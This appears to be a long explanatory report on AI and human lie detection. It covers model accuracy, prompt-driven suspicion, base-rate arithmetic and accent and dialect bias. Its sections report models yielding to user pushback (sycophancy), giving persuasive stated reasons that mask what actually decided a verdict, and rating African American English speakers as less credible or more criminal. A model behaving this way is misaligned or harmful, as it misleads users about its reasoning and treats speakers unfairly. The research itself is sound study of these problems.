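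| Trial clips | 79.6% | 76.3% | 51–52% |
| Staged lies about people | 55.7% | 67.9% | 50% |
| Hotel reviews | 74.5% | 88.1% | not applicable |

GPT-4o beat the small model only on the trial clips, which have the least reliable labels. On the staged lies, where the researchers knew what they had asked each speaker to do, it scored about the same as gemini-1.5-flash did on similar statements and as people usually do.

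The examples in the prompt account for part of GPT-4o's higher scores. It got 71.7% of the trial clips right with randomly chosen examples, and 79.6% when the software picked the labelled examples most similar to each clip. Some speakers appear in more than one clip, so a similar example may well come from the same person or the same trial. For the reviews, an average of about seven of the ten examples closest to a fake review were also fake. A model could therefore do fairly well by copying the most common label among its examples.

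Someone who asks a chatbot about a dispute supplies no labelled examples. Miah and colleagues tested something closer to that situation by giving GPT-4o a transcript and a machine-written description of the video, without examples. It scored 65% on the trial clips and 52% on the staged lies.

Video added very little. One model given video of the staged lies without a transcript scored exactly 50%, and its other scores show that it gave every clip the same label. When Miah and colleagues asked that model to describe a trial clip, it reported a calm woman with few hand gestures, but human annotators had recorded complex hand movements and repeated nodding. A model given the audio did better on the trial clips, at 67%, but scored 49% on the staged lies.

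Miah and colleagues blame the low number of frames that video models process each second. They point out that a simpler neural network they trained on more frames scored 82% on the trial clips from video alone. But the same type of network scored only 54% on the staged lies. They suggest that people who lie on request are better at hiding the visible signs. Another explanation is that the network learned something about the trial clips other than lying, such as the speaker's sex, which correlates with the labels.

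### Why the same model can be credulous or suspicious

A model's accuracy depends on how well it separates lies from truths and on how readily it answers "lie". The prompt and the setting can greatly change how readily it answers "lie" without making it better at telling the two apart. The clearest evidence comes from *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, which tested eight newer models with the three prompts from the earlier chatbot experiment, using 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake. The table below shows results for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with detection and false accusation rates calculated from the published accuracy and truth bias.

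| What the prompt said about lying | Called honest | Detection rate | False accusation rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked whether the writer was lying or truthful | 66.5% | 53% | 14% | 69.5% |
| Warned that the text might be deceptive | 29% | about 80% | about 61% | 59.5% |
| Stated that half the texts were deceptive | 39% | 74% | 48% | 63% |

On the same reviews, a mild warning more than quadrupled the rate at which the model accused honest writers and lowered its accuracy by ten points. An official who adds "this applicant may be lying" to a prompt could have a similar effect without meaning to. But OpenAI's GPT-4.1 called at least 85% of the reviews honest whichever prompt it received, and the same warning raised the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 from 67% to 74.5%. A prompt that works well with one model may therefore work badly with another.

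*Reasoning Isn't Enough* tested whether reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, have less truth bias. On average they called 59.3% of the reviews honest, compared with 71.0% for non-reasoning models. But the average covers only three pairs of models, and in the DeepSeek pair the reasoning model called more reviews honest, 79% against 55%. Reasoning may help, but the comparison can't separate its effect from other differences between the models.

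The setting also affects the model's judgments, as the results for cheating and friendship show. One possible reason is that models learn from text with many stories in which a suspect denies something and turns out to be guilty, and fewer in which someone lies about liking a friend. Nobody has tested this explanation on gemini-1.5-flash. It would fit the adaptive account of human lie detection, in which people also rely heavily on their expectations about the setting.

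Assigning the model a persona has a similar effect. Cohen reports that telling it to act as an FBI analyst or a first-year student changed how often it called people liars but did not make it meaningfully more accurate.

Finally, models may give way to a user who disagrees, which is a form of sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy). Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six models for verdicts on 200 hotel reviews and then challenged their answers. Asking "Are you sure?" made them change between 4% and 11% of their verdicts. When the challenge asserted the opposite verdict, they changed between 16% and 34%, and average accuracy fell from 60% to 54%.

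The size of that fall is doubtful, because Jittham's figures conflict. About 19% of verdicts reportedly went from right to wrong and 6% from wrong to right, which would lower accuracy by 13 points rather than 6. GPT-4.1 initially called 92.5% of the reviews honest, and supposedly called even more of them honest after the script disputed every verdict. Even the neutral question had some effect, so the experiment is still reasonable evidence that pushback changes verdicts, but not of how much accuracy falls.

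*Reasoning Isn't Enough* also describes high truth bias as sycophantic. That description seems poorly supported, because no user in its experiments had expressed a view about the reviews. A model can believe strangers' statements too readily without trying to please the person asking.

### How far the evidence applies to current models

The models in these experiments range from GPT-3.5 to the reasoning models of early 2025. Even Jittham's paper, from August 2026, uses models from 2024 and 2025 and notes that newer ones may behave differently. No published test seems to measure how well a model released in 2026 detects human lies.

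The newest model with any result is probably Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. *How large language models separate truth from lies by modeling the user* reports that this model and ChatGPT-4o each picked the true statement in 24 out of 25 pairs of personal claims. The task was unusually easy, though, because the models already had information about the user and compared a true statement with an invented one instead of judging a single statement. Twenty-five pairs are also too few to show much about how the models would do with other people.

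On the neutral prompt, accuracy rose from 51% for the earliest chatbots to 67% for o3, although the test material was not identical. But GPT-4.1, released the same month as o3, scored 54.5%, so newer models were not reliably better. The hotel reviews have also been public since 2011, so models may have seen them during training. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* argues that this had a negligible effect but doesn't test this claim.

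Models have become much better at long and difficult tasks since these experiments, and the best current ones may well score higher. They are most likely to improve at tasks that depend on more than a speaker's manner, such as comparing a long statement with phone records or finding a contradiction between two interviews. It is less clear that they would do better with a short, unsupported denial. The prompted models tested so far have not outperformed trained classifiers, which average about 74% in the research that Loconte and colleagues pooled.

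### Judging an expert witness

A court may also need to decide how much to rely on an honest expert who could be wrong. In *Evaluating firearm examiner testimony using large language models*, Pompedda, Santtila and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the role of a juror in a mock criminal case. A masked robber had fired a gun into the floor of a shop. Two days later police stopped the defendant's car and found a handgun, and an examiner compared a bullet from the shop with bullets fired from that gun. The examiner was the only witness in the case materials.

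The researchers used seven wordings of the examiner's conclusion, two of which did not declare a match. Half the runs included a cross-examination in which the examiner admitted relying on personal judgment and claimed never to make mistakes. In half the runs, the model first received material from a 2016 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. This material explains that firearm comparison lacks proper scientific validation and that the only well-designed study of examiners allowed for a false match rate as high as 1 in 46. The researchers ran each of the 28 combinations 200 times, for 5,600 responses.

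The model gave 525 guilty verdicts. Only one came from the 2,800 runs that included the report. Cross-examination had almost as large an effect, with 4 guilty verdicts in the runs that included it.

Overall, the model convicted in 9.4% of runs, while human mock jurors in an earlier study of the same case convicted 50.4% of the time. The human jurors never saw the report, so this gap doesn't show that the model is more cautious than people. With neither the report nor the cross-examination, the model convicted in about 52% of the runs in which the examiner declared a match, compared with human rates of 55% to 62% for those wordings. For the wording that follows US Department of Justice guidance, the model convicted in 76% of such runs (152 of 200). Without the report or cross-examination, it therefore relied on the examiner about as much as people did. The main difference was that criticism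 affected the model more, since cross-examination had little effect on the human jurors.

The report may have made such a difference because GPT-4o didn't already know much of what was in it. In a separate quiz, Pompedda and colleagues gave the model 90 true-or-false questions about the report's contents. It got 55.6% right without the report, which is close to guessing, and 93.3% with it. But the prompt used with the report also told the model that it was an expert juror, while the other prompt called it only a juror, so the assigned role could explain part of the effect.

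The experiment also doesn't show that the model became more accurate, because the case is invented and has no correct verdict to compare with. A juror who knows that firearm comparison is less reliable than examiners claim has good reason to be more cautious. But one document almost eliminated guilty verdicts, so whoever chooses the documents has considerable power. A prosecutor might push the verdicts the other way by supplying a favourable review of the method instead, though Pompedda and colleagues didn't test that.

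### Do the stated reasons match what drives the verdict?

Models can nearly always give a reason for a verdict, and a reader may find it persuasive. Miah and colleagues had their models give the verdict first and the reason afterwards, so the reason can't have been a step towards the verdict, although it may refer to features that influenced it. Asking for reasons lowered every model's accuracy on the trial clips and only occasionally improved it on the other material.

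The models gave familiar reasons, often treating specific detail and strong emotion as signs of honesty, and vagueness, hesitation and self-justification as signs of lying. Miah and colleagues checked 86 hotel reviews for which LLaMA 3.1, a small open model from Meta, had mentioned how specific the text was. It called all 67 reviews that lacked detail fake, but 13 were real. It called the other 19 real because they were detailed, but 7 were fake.

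The model did much worse with the staged lies. In 16 cases it called the speaker a liar and cited vagueness, but 11 of those speakers were honest. One honest speaker complained about a former friend and mentioned "that whole reason" without explaining it. People often talk like this about things that upset them, so the vagueness was poor evidence of a lie. But it sounds like a sensible reason, and someone who read only the model's explanation would have had no grounds for doubting it.

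The prompt experiments give a stronger reason to distrust these explanations. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was warned about deception, it changed many of its verdicts on the same reviews. If it had explained one of those new verdicts by citing a lack of detail, the explanation would have been incomplete, because the model might have called the review honest without the warning.

*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) examines a related problem, in which the prompt hints at the answer the user wants. Models were less likely to follow the hint when they reasoned before answering, particularly if their original answer was correct. But when they did follow it, they sometimes gave faulty or one-sided arguments that masked the hint's influence. Reasoning can therefore improve the verdict but also make it harder for a reader to notice when the user's opinion decided it.

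One way to check a model's stated reason is to change only the feature it mentions. If a model says it doubts a statement because the statement lacks detail, someone can add a few harmless details and ask again. They can also keep the original statement and change the prompt. If the verdict changes with the prompt but not with the added details, the stated reason probably didn't decide the verdict.

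### When the model hears only one side

In nearly all these experiments, the model received the speaker's own words or a recording. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel usually gives it much less. Suppose a woman asks whether her flatmate is lying. She writes that he "claims" he paid his half of the electricity bill in cash, that she clearly remembers he didn't, and that he became defensive when she asked about it.

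The model has a full account from her and only a few words about him, so it can't determine whether he gave details that she left out, such as the day he paid or where he got the cash. His defensiveness would be weak evidence even if the model had seen it, and it has only her description. She could have honestly forgotten the payment. Her message may also mislead without containing anything false, because she chose what to include.

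The biases found in the experiments would probably work against the flatmate. Gemini-1.5-flash tended to accept ordinary personal statements and to disbelieve people who denied wrongdoing. A model with both tendencies would accept her account and doubt his. If these tendencies carry over to written accounts of a quarrel, which nobody has shown, they would favour whoever asks the model.

A model's tendency to please the user could add to this. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, point out that most earlier research measured sycophancy as agreement with a user's stated belief that researchers could check. They propose a broader idea, social sycophancy, which means protecting the user's desired self-image too much. The woman hasn't asked the model to agree that she is fair and has a good memory, but an answer that took the flatmate's side might imply that she is unfair or has a poor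 memory. A model could avoid implying this by calling him a liar, or by describing her suspicion as understandable in a way that she reads as agreement.

Her opinion is also hard to remove from the question. In Jittham's experiment, the user's view came after the model's own verdict, so the change could be measured. Here, her view is already in the first message, in the word "claims" and in the description of how he reacted. She could roughly gauge its influence by rewriting the message as he might have written it, with the same agreed facts, and putting it to the chatbot in a new conversation. If the chatbot then says that she is the one who is lying or mistaken, its first answer depended on who was telling the story. If it sides with her both times, that is slightly more reassuring, but both versions came from her and may leave out the same facts. A bank record of a cash withdrawal, or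 a message from the day he says he paid, would be better evidence than either answer.

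## What does an accuracy figure mean for one speaker?

An accuracy figure describes how often a judge is right over many statements. It doesn't give the chance that a particular person the judge calls a liar is lying, which also depends on how likely a lie was beforehand. If one claimant in ten is lying, most of the people that a tool with 74.4% accuracy calls liars will be honest.

### Accuracy changes with the share of lies

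Suppose a share p of the statements are lies. The judge catches a share D of those lies (the detection rate), so correct accusations make up p × D of all verdicts. The remaining 1 − p of the statements are honest. The judge wrongly accuses a share F of them (the false accusation rate) and recognises the other 1 − F. Adding the two kinds of correct verdict gives:

Accuracy = p × D + (1 − p) × (1 − F)

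In *Deception and Deception Detection*, Levine calls this the Park-Levine probability model and warns that conclusions about accuracy at one base rate don't apply at another. The table applies the formula to the average person in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis, to gemini-1.5-flash in the study where it called most suspects liars, and to someone who believes everybody.

| Judge | 10% lies | 50% lies | 90% lies |
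|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 60% | 54% | 48% |
| Gemini-1.5-flash, cheating interrogations | 26% | 53% | 79% |
| Someone who believes everybody | 90% | 50% | 10% |

Each judge in the table is equally good at distinguishing lies from truths at every base rate. Gemini's accuracy triples from the first column to the last only because it labels nearly everyone a liar, and a larger share of the speakers in the last column are lying.

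The formula assumes that D and F stay the same when lies become rarer, which might not hold if judges notice the change and adjust. In *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine, Clare and colleagues tested the formula in three experiments with live conversations. Accuracy rose in a straight line with the share of honest messages, as the formula predicts, whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched.

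### A thousand claimants

Suppose 1,000 people make a claim and 100 of them are lying. Suppose also that a tool checks every claim with 74.4% accuracy, the figure Loconte and colleagues found for trained software, and that it is right equally often about liars and honest people.

| | Flagged as lying | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 74 | 26 | 100 |
| Honest | 230 | 670 | 900 |
| Total | about 305 | about 695 | 1,000 |

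The tool flags about 305 people, and roughly three in four of them are honest. It makes about 256 mistakes, while an official who believed everyone would make 100. The tool still provides some information, because 24% of the people it flags are lying, compared with 10% of all claimants and under 4% of those it doesn't flag.

The likelihood ratio, 74.4 divided by 25.6 or about 2.9, gives the same result for a single person. A 10% suspicion that the person is lying means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 2.9 gives 2.9 to 9, a probability of 24%.

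Gemini's ratio in the interrogation study was only about 1.07. The next table shows how much an accusation from each judge should raise an existing suspicion.

| Suspicion beforehand | After Gemini's accusation (ratio 1.07) | After an average person's (1.2) | After the tool's (2.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 10.6% | 12% | 24% |
| 50% | 52% | 55% | 74% |
| 90% | 91% | 92% | 96% |

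In the 50% row alone, the tool's accuracy equals the chance that an accused person is lying. In most experiments, half the speakers are lying, which may be why people so easily confuse the two figures.

The ratio also depends on the assumption that the tool does equally well with liars and honest people. A tool that detected 60% of lies and wrongly flagged 11.2% of honest speakers would have the same 74.4% accuracy on a balanced set of statements, but its ratio would be 5.4. A tool that detected 90% of lies and wrongly flagged 41.2% of honest speakers would also be 74.4% accurate, but its ratio would be 2.2. Anyone considering such a tool therefore needs both error rates.

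### Why the base rate is rarely known

To use these tables, an official has to know how common lying is among the people being judged. Undetected lies don't appear in any record, and the lies that are detected aren't a random sample. Refusal rates can't be used instead, because if officials disbelieve too many applicants, the records will show too many liars, and the next official who relies on them will start out too suspicious.

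Surveys of how often people lie don't solve the problem either. Levine reports that a few prolific liars tell most lies, so hardly anyone lies at the average rate. The rate in daily life is also a poor guide to how often people lie when they have a lot to gain or lose from a claim.

In principle, someone could estimate the share of claimants who are lying from the share the tool flags. If the tool flags 30.5% of all claimants, and it catches 74.4% of liars and wrongly flags 25.6% of truthful claimants, then about 10% are lying. But if it wrongly flags 30% of the truthful claimants in this group, only about 1% are lying, and if it wrongly flags 20%, about 19% are. Few tools have had their error rates measured precisely enough for this in the setting where someone wants to use them.

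An official who doesn't know the base rate can still try several plausible values. If the conclusion at 5% differs from the conclusion at 30%, the tool's result isn't enough to decide the case.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Sensitivity here means how well a judge tells lies from honest statements, although in medicine it means the detection rate. The threshold is how strong the signs of lying must be before the judge says "lie". Lowering the threshold catches more liars but also accuses more honest people, and sensitivity stays the same.

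A polygraph records bodily responses such as heart rate while someone answers questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives an example in which 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, are tested. The example applies the same test at two thresholds and assumes the test is more accurate than the evidence supports.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
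|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Overall accuracy | 84% | 99.5% |
| Likelihood ratio | 5 | about 51 |

The high threshold is much more accurate overall but misses eight of the ten spies. Failing is also much stronger evidence of spying at that threshold, although 39 of the 41 people who fail are loyal. The Council concluded that using the polygraph meant an unacceptable choice between accusing too many loyal employees and missing too many real threats.

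Giving a model a theory of deception can shift its threshold, as a warning in the prompt did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) had four models judge 700 statements according to each of seven theories of deception. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek's V4 Flash, are newer than any in the experiments described earlier. Overall accuracy was 54.6%, about the same as people's. The table shows three of the theories, with the last two columns calculated from the published error rates.

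| Theory in the prompt | Detection rate | False accusation rate | Reported accuracy | Accuracy if half were lies | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-default theory (people are mostly honest) | 12.8% | 11.3% | 57.9% | 50.8% | 1.1 |
| Verifiability approach (liars avoid details that others can check) | 78.3% | 60.6% | 55.2% | 58.9% | 1.3 |
| Details and complications (honest accounts have more of both) | 64.6% | 45.2% | 58.8% | 59.7% | 1.4 |

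Truth-default theory has a higher reported accuracy than the verifiability approach because 416 of the 700 statements were honest, which favours any judge who rarely calls a statement a lie. With equal numbers of lies and truths, truth-default theory would score barely above chance and well below the verifiability approach. Calling all 700 statements honest would have scored 59.4%, more than any of the seven theories.

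The gap was much wider in one set of 112 interviews about cheating, 94 of them honest. When the models could also look up passages from the theorists' own work, they were right 74% of the time with truth-default theory and 29% with interpersonal deception theory, which treats lying as an interaction between speaker and listener. Under both theories, they labeled a slightly larger share of honest students than of liars as lying, so the label was not evidence that a student had lied.

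Markowitz and Levine conclude that the seven theories gave the models a rule to use when they lacked useful evidence, but didn't help them find more of it. Across the theories, accuracy varied by about 8 percentage points, while the share of statements the models called honest varied by 56 points.

### A second run is not a second witness

Running the tool a second time on the same words gives weaker evidence than the first run, because the same model will tend to repeat its mistakes. If one accusation raises a suspicion from 10% to 24%, a second with independent errors would multiply the odds by 2.9 again and raise the suspicion to 48%. If the second verdict always matches the first, the suspicion stays at 24%.

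Velutharambath and colleagues found signs of such repeatable mistakes in the reasons language models gave for their verdicts. The models often accepted false statements because the tone seemed sincere, and one model, Mistral, relied mostly on whether a claim was factually plausible. Running a model again doesn't change a false statement's sincere tone or make a true story more plausible, so the model may repeat its mistake.

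If repeated runs give different verdicts, the case is close to the model's threshold and a single answer means little. A consistent verdict may still be wrong. The National Research Council points out that a reliable polygraph test, likewise, has little use unless it also measures what it is supposed to measure.

An official can make the same mistake by counting one piece of evidence twice. Suppose an applicant's vague account has already made the official suspicious, and the tool then flags the account because it contains few details. Multiplying the odds by 2.9 would be wrong, because the official's suspicion is already based on the vagueness.

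In medicine, a positive result on an imperfect screening test can be followed by a more accurate test. The National Research Council found no such follow-up test for the polygraph. It advised that, if agencies use the polygraph at all, they should treat a failed test only as a reason to start a detailed investigation, not as grounds for action against an employee. The same advice seems right for software that judges statements. An investigation may find a phone record or a second witness, and although these can be wrong too, it is probably not for the same reasons as the software.

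### How much suspicion is enough?

Loconte and colleagues note that researchers often consider 70% accuracy too low for sensitive settings. Whether it is too low depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

Let s be the probability that a claimant is lying, given all the evidence. Suppose that wrongly disbelieving an honest person is ten times as bad as believing a liar. Disbelieving the claimant then has an expected harm of 10 × (1 − s), and believing them has an expected harm of s. Disbelief is the better choice only if s is greater than 10 × (1 − s), which means s must be above 10/11, or about 91% (odds of 10 to 1).

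An accusation from the tool multiplies the odds that the claimant is lying by 2.9, so it can change the official's decision only if those odds were already at least about 3.4 to 1, a suspicion of about 78%. Below that, the official should believe the claimant whatever the tool's verdict. With gemini-1.5-flash, the suspicion would have to be above 90% already.

If the official starts at 10%, an accusation would need a likelihood ratio of 90 to justify disbelief. Even in the polygraph example with the high threshold, the ratio is only about 51.

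If both mistakes are instead equally bad, as they might be for an insurer that considers only money, disbelieving a speaker makes sense once the probability of a lie exceeds 50%. The tool's accusation is enough to reach that threshold if the probability was already at least about 26%. The ten-to-one ratio is a moral judgment, so no test of the software can show whether it is right. But anyone who chooses a threshold is also deciding how bad one mistake is relative to the other, including a developer who keeps the default of 50%.

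Legal standards of proof reflect similar judgments. Civil courts commonly ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, which people often read as a probability above 50%. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt and generally refuse to put a number on it. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means punishing an innocent person is ten times as bad as letting a guilty one escape, it gives the 91% calculated above, although Blackstone wasn't proposing a formula.

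These standards apply to the facts that a party has to prove, and a speaker's honesty is only part of the evidence for those facts. An honest witness can be wrong, as the shop assistant was, and a man who lies about where he was may be hiding an affair rather than a robbery. Even when everyone accepts that he lied, the court still has to decide what the lie implies.

A likelihood ratio is also an average over the speakers in a study, but a court has to decide about one person. Suppose the tool still catches 74.4% of lies but wrongly flags 40% of honest people who are speaking a second language. For these speakers, its ratio is about 1.9 instead of 2.9, and a flag should raise a 10% suspicion of lying to only 17%. An official who used the published ratio would be too suspicious of every such speaker the tool flagged.

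## Do accent and dialect lower a speaker's credibility, with people and with models?

People sometimes believe a speaker less because of an accent or dialect, but the effect is usually small, and several attempts to repeat the best-known experiment found no effect. Text-based language models show this bias more consistently. In the largest test, all 19 models rated people who wrote in African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak, as less educated than people who wrote the same thing in standard English. Fourteen of the 19 also rated the AAE text as less credible. Researchers know much less about models that process speech.

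### Accents and trivia

An accent is a way of pronouncing a language, while a dialect also has its own grammar and vocabulary. Either could lower a speaker's credibility by triggering a stereotype. A foreign accent might also lower credibility without any prejudice, because unfamiliar speech is harder to follow and listeners may mistake that difficulty for a sign that the statement is false. Similarly, people are more likely to believe a printed statement when its colour makes it easy to read.

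In *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?*, Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010) tried to isolate the effect of the effort it takes to understand an accent. Twenty-eight Americans listened to 45 trivia statements, such as the claim that a giraffe can go without water longer than a camel, read by native speakers and by speakers with a mild or heavy foreign accent. The researchers explained that the speakers were only reading out what the experimenter had written, and had each participant record a few statements first to make this clear, so the speaker's honesty shouldn't have mattered. Participants marked each statement on a 14 cm line from "definitely false" to "definitely true".

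In a second experiment, the researchers told 27 people beforehand that they were studying whether speech that is hard to understand is also harder to believe. The table gives the average distance from the "false" end of the line.

| Speaker | No warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Native | 7.59 cm | 7.47 cm |
| Mild accent | 6.95 cm | 7.52 cm |
| Heavy accent | 6.84 cm | 6.90 cm |

Without the warning, listeners rated statements about 0.7 cm lower, or 5% of the line, when the speaker had an accent. The midpoint is 7 cm, so they leaned very slightly towards believing native speakers and disbelieving the others. The warning removed the gap for mild accents but not for heavy ones. Lev-Ari and Keysar attribute the gap to the effort of understanding accented speech rather than to prejudice, partly because participants couldn't identify the speakers' native languages afterwards. But listeners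 can distrust foreigners in general without knowing where a speaker comes from.

Others have had trouble repeating the result. In *Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?*, Lorenzoni, Faccio and Navarrete (2024) describe two attempts that found no effect, one with Brazilian Portuguese and Korean accents and one with several accents in Switzerland. In the first, adding background noise to the recordings also made no difference to belief, even though noise, like an accent, makes speech harder to follow.

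Lorenzoni and colleagues then tested the idea differently. People tend to believe a statement more after hearing it twice, probably because it has become easier to process. If a foreign accent makes statements harder to process, repetition should help accented speakers less. Sixty Italians heard statements from either native speakers or foreign speakers from 16 countries. Repetition raised belief by a similar amount in both groups. Other listeners rated the foreign speakers less favourably on social traits, but the truth ratings did not show this bias.

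The largest gap comes from a study of Polish accents in Britain. Grabka and Lev-Ari (2021) acknowledge that the original effect has not always replicated, but they found it in their follow-up with 220 British listeners. Listeners first heard eight short stories in either British or Polish accents. They then rated the truth of trivia statements read in both accents. Those who had heard the stories in British accents gave an average rating of 60 out of 100 to statements in a British accent and 38 to those in a Polish one. Among those who had heard the stories in Polish accents, the gap was smaller, at 58 against 44. These listeners also understood the Polish accent better, which fits the explanation based on effort.

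Barlow, Beardsley and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of exposure and explicit stereotypes on veracity judgments*, repeated this study by playing the same recordings to 216 listeners, and did not find the effect. Average ratings were all between 53 and 55, whatever the accent and whichever stories people had heard first. Listeners who held more negative stereotypes of Polish migrants gave lower truth ratings in general, not specifically to Polish speakers.

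The two studies may have reached different results because listeners in the replication understood the accent better. When asked to write down Polish-accented sentences, British listeners without practice got about 36 of 60 words right in the original study and about 50 in the replication. If effort causes disbelief, listeners who follow an accent easily should not doubt the speaker because of it. Barlow and colleagues make this point, but their result is equally compatible with accent having no effect on belief. They also list Hanzlíková and Skarnitzl's *Credibility of native and non-native speakers of English revisited* among the studies that did find an effect, so the evidence is mixed.

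Research on hiring points to prejudice as a cause of accent bias. *Is Your Accent Right for the Job?*, a meta-analysis of 139 effect sizes, found that people rated candidates with a standard accent as more hireable, by about half a standard deviation. This gap did not vary significantly with how easy the candidates were to understand, but it did vary with their perceived social status. Hiring someone is a different decision from believing them, but jurors also judge the speaker and not only the testimony. A juror who found a witness less credible because of a low-status accent would commit testimonial injustice.

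### Witnesses and defendants

Trivia experiments leave out most of what matters in court, where a speaker may have a reason to lie. In mock-juror studies, which are closer to court conditions, participants read or hear about a criminal case and then rate a witness or choose a verdict. The researchers vary only how someone in the case speaks.

In Britain, Frumkin and Thompson (2020) showed 90 people one of three videos of an eyewitness. Viewers rated the witness as more accurate and credible with Received Pronunciation, the traditional prestige accent, than with Multicultural London English, which is common among young people in London's diverse districts. In *Not all eyewitnesses are equal* (Frumkin and Stone, 2020), 254 people listened to witness statements, and the effect of an accent also depended on the witness's race and age. Frumkin, Stone and Spiller (2025) got different results in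 *Avatars and humans may not elicit the same accent-related biases*, where computer-generated figures delivered the testimony. The size of any accent effect may therefore depend a good deal on how researchers present the witness.

In *Interpreting accent in the courtroom*, however, participants rated witnesses who testified through an interpreter as more credible and more honest when the interpreter had a foreign accent. This result is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that accents lower credibility. Perhaps the accent made the interpreter sound like an authentic speaker of the witness's language.

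The results of American studies of African American English (AAE) are just as mixed. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2022 experiment in which a Black speaker gave an alibi. Listeners found the speaker less trustworthy, less educated and more criminal when the alibi was in AAE than when it was in standard English.

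Kurinec and Weaver (2019) ran two mock-juror studies in which they varied the speaker's dialect and race. The speaker was a defence witness in the first study and the defendant in the second. Jurors in both studies considered the AAE speaker less professional and less educated. But in the second study, when the evidence favoured the prosecution, jurors believed the defendant less and convicted him more often if he spoke standard English. Kurinec and Weaver suggest a "black sheep effect", in which people are harsher on a wrongdoer from their own group than on an outsider.

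That finding looks fragile. More than half of the jurors who heard the AAE-speaking defendant thought he was speaking a standard dialect, probably because the recording contained only about one AAE feature in every 14 to 20 words. When Kurinec and Weaver kept only the jurors who had identified both his race and his dialect, the difference in credibility was no longer statistically significant. However, when the evidence favoured the defence, these jurors convicted the AAE speaker more often than the standard-dialect speaker. In both studies, AAE speakers made a worse overall impression, and jurors with a worse impression of the defendant convicted more often. The dialect may therefore affect verdicts indirectly even where its direct effect is unclear.

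The best-known real case is the 2013 trial of George Zimmerman in Florida for killing Trayvon Martin, an unarmed Black 17-year-old. Rachel Jeantel, a friend who had been on the phone with Martin shortly before he died, was a crucial prosecution witness. She spoke AAE, and linguists later showed that her grammar closely followed the dialect's rules, but people in court and in the media dismissed her testimony as incomprehensible and not credible. Tunley (2017), writing on a translation company's blog, quotes a reporter who called her speech "an alien tongue" to most of the jurors.

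The jury acquitted Zimmerman. Jeantel's dialect may have contributed, but King and Rickford (2023) write that it is difficult to identify any single factor behind the decision. They also mention the make-up of the jury and the charge of second-degree murder, which may have been too ambitious. The case illustrates that a juror who can't follow a witness may consider her honest and still give her evidence no weight, a difficulty that rating scales tend to hide.

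### The same words in two dialects

It is easier to isolate the effect of dialect in a language model, because the researcher can show it the same message twice. This is a matched-guise test, an experiment that presents the same content in two accents or dialects and compares the ratings. Linguists have used the method with human listeners since 1960. Hofmann and colleagues adapted it for models with pairs of tweets like this one:

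- AAE: "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream"
- Standard English: "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream"

In AAE, "be" in this position marks something that happens regularly, so it isn't a mistake. The researchers put each tweet into a sentence such as "A person who says this tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with words such as "intelligent" or "lazy". They never mentioned race, so if the probabilities differ between the two versions, the dialect must be the reason.

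The models included several versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, along with GPT-3.5 and a 2023 version of GPT-4. The five adjectives GPT-4 linked most strongly to African American English (AAE) were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked it openly about African Americans, the top adjectives were all flattering, including "intelligent" and "brilliant". Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers filtered open racism out of the training data and trained models to avoid expressing it, but did nothing about prejudice against a dialect. Larger models showed more of this hidden prejudice than smaller ones, although they understood AAE better.

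The researchers then asked the models to judge a person accused of an unspecified crime, with a text by the defendant as the only evidence. The models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English (AAE) and 62.1% when it was in standard English. In a second version, where the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for AAE and 22.8% for standard English.

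A tweet about bad dreams is no evidence of a crime, so neither conviction rate is justified, and only the gap between them is informative. That gap combines results from matched pairs and from unrelated tweets in the two dialects, so differences in topic may account for part of it, though Hofmann and colleagues report similar results for both kinds of text. All these models are now obsolete, and none was asked whether the defendant was telling the truth.

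### A test of 19 newer models

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) did ask about credibility. Between January and March 2026, he tested 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. He varied the dialect of a text in one experiment and the writer's name in the other.

For the dialect experiment, he wrote 15 short self-introductions and 20 messages expressing anger or frustration, then rewrote each one in AAE using nine grammatical features from linguists' descriptions. The models answered yes-or-no questions about the texts, such as whether the message was credible. The table shows how much the share of "yes" answers changed when the text was in AAE.

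| Question | Average change (percentage points) | Models that changed in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77.4 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −68.8 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −30.5 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −17.9 | 16 of 19 |
| Credible message | −14.2 | 14 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9.1 | 18 of 19 |
| Angry | +15.3 | 19 of 19 |

The effect on credibility is real but among the less consistent ones, since five models did not rate AAE texts as less credible. It is also harder to excuse than the effect on professional tone. Rating AAE as unprofessional might only reflect what many employers expect, but a message's dialect has no bearing on whether it is true. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was the most extreme model. It associated the AAE introductions with prison in 22% of its answers and the standard versions in none.

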